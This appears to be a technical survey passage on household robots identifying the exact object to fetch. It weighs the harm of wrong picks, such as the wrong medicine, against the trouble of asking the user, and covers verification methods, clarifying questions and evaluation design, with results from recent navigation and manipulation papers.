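Benchmarks count every substitution as one failure, but the consequences differ enormously:

| Wrong object | Likely harm | When somebody notices | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Annoyance | Usually at once | Yes, unless the robot has broken or thrown away the right one |
| Key | Somebody can't get in, or a stranger can | At the door, or much later if the robot gave the key away | Usually, though it may take a new lock |
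| Medicine box | The wrong drug or the wrong strength | Perhaps only after someone has taken it | Often not |
| Person | A private letter or a dose goes to somebody else | Perhaps when the right person complains | A parcel can come back, but nobody can unread a letter |

A wrong door key is easier to detect than the wrong medicine, because it usually fails in the lock before it does any damage. Two boxes of tablets from the same manufacturer may differ only in the printed strength, and the wrong one opens just as easily. A robot that delivers a letter to the wrong twin may get no warning at all, since a twin who is expecting a letter might accept it.

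These differences should affect how sure a robot must be before it acts. If a mistake does harm $H$ and a question causes the user trouble $c$, measured in the same units, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is greater than $c/H$. If a question causes 1 unit of trouble and fetching the wrong mug does 20 units of harm, the robot should ask when its chance of error exceeds 5%. For the wrong medicine, with a harm of 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.01%. None of the recognition systems described here comes close to that error rate, so a robot that fetches medicine needs a check that doesn't depend on general appearance.

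A team that tunes its robot for the highest success rate can end up with the wrong setting for such a task. When Deng and colleagues made their robot accept matches more easily, its success rate fell by 1.1 percentage points. Making the robot stricter lowered it by 1.9 points, because a robot that wrongly rejects the right place may never return to it. With medicine, however, accepting the wrong box is a worse mistake than rejecting the right one, which only means the robot comes back empty-handed.

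## Verifying the object before and after acting

A robot can correct a mistaken match more easily before it has moved anything than after it has delivered the wrong mug. Before moving any object, it can look at every candidate, get a better view of any doubtful ones, compare their details with the reference images, and ask the user which one is meant if two still match.

### Comparing all the candidates

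Suppose the user's mug and four lookalikes are in different parts of a kitchen, and the robot meets them in random order. It accepts the right mug 90% of the time and each lookalike 10% of the time, with independent errors. If it takes the first mug it accepts, the earlier formula for stopping at the first match gives its chance of success:

$$\frac{0.9}{5}\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+0.9^4\right)=0.18\times 4.095\approx 0.74$$

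The robot rejects all five mugs with probability $0.1\times0.9^4$, or about 7%, and takes a lookalike in the remaining 20% of cases. More lookalikes make the results much worse, even though the robot's recognition is no worse:

| Lookalikes | Right mug | Wrong mug | No mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 19.7% | 6.6% |
| 9 | 58.6% | 37.5% | 3.9% |
| 19 | 39.5% | 59.1% | 1.4% |

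A robot that looks at all five mugs first can follow a stricter rule. It takes a mug only if it accepts exactly one, and otherwise asks the user. Under this rule, it takes the right mug without help in 59% of cases, takes a lookalike in 3%, and asks in the other 38%. If the user always answers correctly, it ends up with the right mug in 97% of cases.

The stricter rule gives little protection when the right mug isn't in the kitchen. With only the four lookalikes present, the robot accepts exactly one of them 29% of the time, while under the first-match rule it takes one 34% of the time. Better recognition helps more here. If the robot accepted each lookalike only 2% of the time, the 29% would fall to 8%.

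*ProCompNav* measured the benefit of delaying judgment in simulated buildings, where the robot knew only the target's category and could question a simulated user. A robot that judged each candidate as soon as it found one succeeded in 10.5% of episodes. Collecting candidates before judging each one separately raised success to 17.5%. Comparing the collected candidates with each other and asking yes-or-no questions about their differences raised it to 23.7%.

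Most of the remaining failures happened before any comparison. In 436 of the 831 episodes, the robot never added the target to its collection. In the other 395, it chose the right object 66% of the time.

### Getting a better view

People often walk up to an object to make sure of it, and Lei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation*, built a simulated robot that does the same. When it sees an object of the right category, it counts the keypoints, or small visual details, that match between its view and the goal image. It then has three options:

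- With enough matches, it commits to the object and goes there. It needs more matches from far away than from close up.
- With too few matches at close range, it rejects the object and explores elsewhere.
- Otherwise, it moves closer and counts again.

This explore-verify-exploit method raised success from 56.1%, the best earlier result, to 70.2%. The team also tested a version that used one fixed threshold and couldn't move closer for another look. This lowered success from 66.6% to 59.0% with one way of identifying the goal's category, and from 68.4% to 62.0% with another. Deng and colleagues have since achieved higher success rates, but the comparison is still good evidence for moving closer to check.

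In *CLOSER*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to label each view of a candidate as the target, not the target, or uncertain. A small network combines the labels from up to four different views. If the result is uncertain, the robot approaches the candidate until a new view settles whether it is the target. Once the robot is within a metre, it has to choose yes or no.

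The team added this check to VLFM, an existing search system:

| Version | Stopped at a wrong object | Rejected a right object | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM alone | 19.4% | 13.8% | 63.6% |
| Yes-or-no check | 13.6% | 14.2% | 64.4% |
| "Uncertain" allowed, no planned approach | 8.7% | 15.1% | 65.3% |
| "Uncertain" allowed, with approach | 6.4% | 9.3% | 66.1% |

The third version rejected more correct objects because the robot often moved on without getting a better view of them. Even the full method raised success by only 2.5 points, since many episodes that no longer ended at a wrong object ran out of time or ended in a collision instead. Stopping at the wrong object less often is still useful when the goal is the grandmother's mug.

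A simple confidence threshold is a poor substitute for the trained "uncertain" label. The threshold correctly flagged 81.4% of inadequate views as uncertain in familiar types of scene, but only 46.8% in deliberately difficult scenes. With the trained label, the rate fell less, from 84.6% to 79.2%.

These results concern categories, so any bed met the goal of finding a bed. The paper's breakdown of mistakes covers confusions such as accepting a sofa as a bed, which happened for 79.2% of such candidates with the detector alone and 35.4% with *CLOSER*. The breakdown doesn't show how well the method would tell two beds apart. In one recurring failure, the tracker can switch from the candidate to a similar-looking neighbour, so the stored views come from two different objects. With two mugs side by side, the robot could see the chip on one and then pick up the other. Discarding the stored views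 whenever the tracked object's position jumps would reduce this risk.

A team would also need a different definition of an adequate view. Wu and colleagues counted a view as adequate if the candidate was near enough, large enough in the picture and not too hidden. A mug whose chip faces the wall can pass all three tests. For this goal, an adequate view has to show the part of the rim where the chip should be, so the robot may have to go round the table.

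### Matching details and geometry

A robot that relies on keypoint counts can mistake one mug for another from the same set when they share most of their pattern. A geometric check is stricter because the matched points must all fit one position of the object relative to the camera. This removes accidental matches, such as a flower on one side of the mug matched to a similar flower on the other. But a lookalike with the same shape and print can still pass, so the robot also has to compare the chip in a close-up.

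Geometry can also be precise. Deng and colleagues' robot estimated where the goal image was taken from with an average error of 21 centimetres in position and about one degree in direction. If the mug has moved since the photograph was taken, though, the program should crop both pictures to the mug before matching them, so that the room doesn't distort the result.

*SplatSearch* (2025) avoids some of the walking by building a 3D model from views the robot already has and rendering the candidate object from new angles. This can help when the goal photograph shows a couch from an unusual side. It is risky when the robot must identify a chipped mug, because a rendering can't provide evidence about a part of the rim that no camera has captured.

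*VLingNav* (2026) recognises a pictured object through a trained model's reasoning instead of explicit matching. It reports 60.8% success, about the same as UniGoal, which uses keypoint matching. The two systems also explore differently, so their success rates don't show which one recognises objects better.

### Asking or declining

If two candidates still fit, the robot should ask the user, but many agents choose one instead. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a household agent that could question the user, and tested it on 241 simulated tasks. One instruction was to fetch "a timekeeping device" from a desk that held several candidates, and the agent picked the wrong one without asking.

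The team examined 100 episodes and found 53 failures. Confusing one object with another caused 25 of them, and leaving out a necessary action, such as a question, caused 17. Asking would not always have been the natural remedy. In one episode, the agent took a blue alarm clock even though the instruction had already specified a white one.

Training can teach agents to ask more useful questions. After practice that included a reward for asking, success on deliberately ambiguous tasks rose from 36.9% to 56.9%. A real robot succeeded on 55% of its tasks and asked an average of 0.55 questions per task, so it asked none in at least 45% of them.

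Success on a whole task doesn't show whether an agent asks questions well, because it also depends on finding the object. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests this skill separately. The agent gets a description of the target and sees a series of pictures. The first ones show lookalikes, which an image editor made by changing details such as colour, and the last shows the target. The agent can accept each picture, reject it or ask a question. The finish rate is the share of episodes in which every decision is correct, so an agent that always rejects scores zero.

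| Model | Questions per picture | Finish rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.96 | 89.4% |
| Light-CoNav, trained for this task | 0.20 | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 0.12 | 27.6% |

When the description gave only a category, such as "bed", Light-CoNav finished 3% of episodes and Qwen3-VL 1%. Zorzi and colleagues report that both tended to decide immediately when they had the least information. The Gemini result shows that the task was solvable in December 2025, but Gemini is too large to run on most robots.

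The form of the question matters too. *ProCompNav* looks for a feature that only some candidates have, then asks whether the target has it. Each answer can rule out several candidates, so three questions are enough to identify one mug among eight if each question splits the remaining mugs in half. All 20 people in a user study preferred these questions to open-ended ones, and their median response time was 2.7 seconds instead of 9.3.

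A wrong answer can eliminate the right object, and the program can't restore it. When the researchers reversed 20% of the simulated answers, success fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. Replacing the same share with "I don't know" lowered it only to 21.2%, so the robot should let users give that answer. In a home, the robot can also send the user a picture of the candidates, which the benchmark doesn't allow. Questions about appearance can't distinguish duplicates, so for those the robot should ask where the user left the object.

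If nobody answers, the robot should leave the mugs where they are and report which ones it couldn't tell apart. Neither *ProCompNav* nor the test by Zorzi and colleagues shows how reliably an agent would decline when the right object is missing, because both assume the target is present.

### Checking again after the grasp

The best time for another check is while the robot is holding the mug, because it can turn the mug in front of the camera to show sides that were hidden on the shelf, and can put it back where it was if the check fails. If the robot has set the mug down near others on the way, it should check once more at the tray.

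This check needs evidence that doesn't come from the planner's encoder, which may already have merged the two mugs:

| Evidence | Can it separate duplicates? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second encoder, applied to close-ups | No | It may merge the same mugs |
| A tag on the object | Yes | It can come off, or the reader can pick up a neighbour's tag |
| An unbroken track from the mug the user tapped | Yes | One unnoticed switch makes it worthless |
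| The owner | Only with knowledge of a hidden mark or the object's history | A hurried owner may not look closely |

A team should test a second encoder on the lookalikes that the planner took by mistake, because an encoder can score well on randomly chosen pairs of mugs and still miss those mistakes. The team should also count how often the encoder rejects the right mug, since the user has to answer a question after each false alarm.

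If two kinds of evidence disagree, the robot should stop and show the owner what it found. For example, if a close-up of the lent key matches perfectly but the tracking record has a two-second gap, the robot should treat the key as unidentified.

### Designing an evaluation

*ManipScope* (Li, Li et al., 2026) shows why an evaluation has to record which object a robot chooses. It tested twelve trained robot-control networks on eleven simulated scenes that required a choice. In 84.6% of failures, the robot moved an object it should have left alone.

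The next test kept the starting scene the same and changed only which object the instruction named. Ten of the networks followed every version of the instruction in 3.9% of 1,000 starting scenes, below the 16% expected from random choice. A GPT-6 agent scored 88%, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. The networks could score below chance because they tended to prefer the same object each time. For example, a robot that always takes the left of two mugs is right half the time but never follows both instructions.

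An evaluation for the mugs could work like this:

1. Put the target and four lookalikes in every ordinary trial. *Distracted Robot* (2025) found target confusion with as few as one extra object in the scene, so a separate set of trials can start with one lookalike and add more.
2. Make each mug the target in turn from the same starting layout, with reference images of that mug. Repeat this with new layouts.
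3. Add trials in which the target is missing and the right response is to say so.
4. Label the mugs underneath, where the robot can't see, so that the evaluators always know which is which.
5. Give credit only if the target itself ends on the tray.
6. State the chance level. A random choice among five mugs is right 20% of the time, and five random choices are right for all five targets only 0.03% of the time.
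7. Report how often the robot asked or declined, because a robot that always asks could otherwise get a perfect score.

Evaluators also need to separate choosing the wrong mug from dropping the right one. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) sorts trials into successful grasps, failed grasps of the right object, attempts on the wrong object, and no attempt. Any contact with the wrong object counts as an attempt on it, which could include an accidental brush. Li and colleagues also record the first candidate that the robot moves by at least 5 centimetres. This second measure excludes light touches but misses a robot that grips a mug without moving it, so both measures are worth recording.

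Suppose that in 100 trials with the target present, the robot goes for the right mug 70 times, goes for a lookalike 25 times and attempts nothing 5 times. It gets 56 of the 70 right mugs and 20 of the 25 lookalikes onto the tray. Its success rate is 56%, but it would be 76% if any mug counted. A perfect grip would raise the true success rate to 70%, while perfect recognition with the present grip would raise it to 76%, so the team should work on recognition first.
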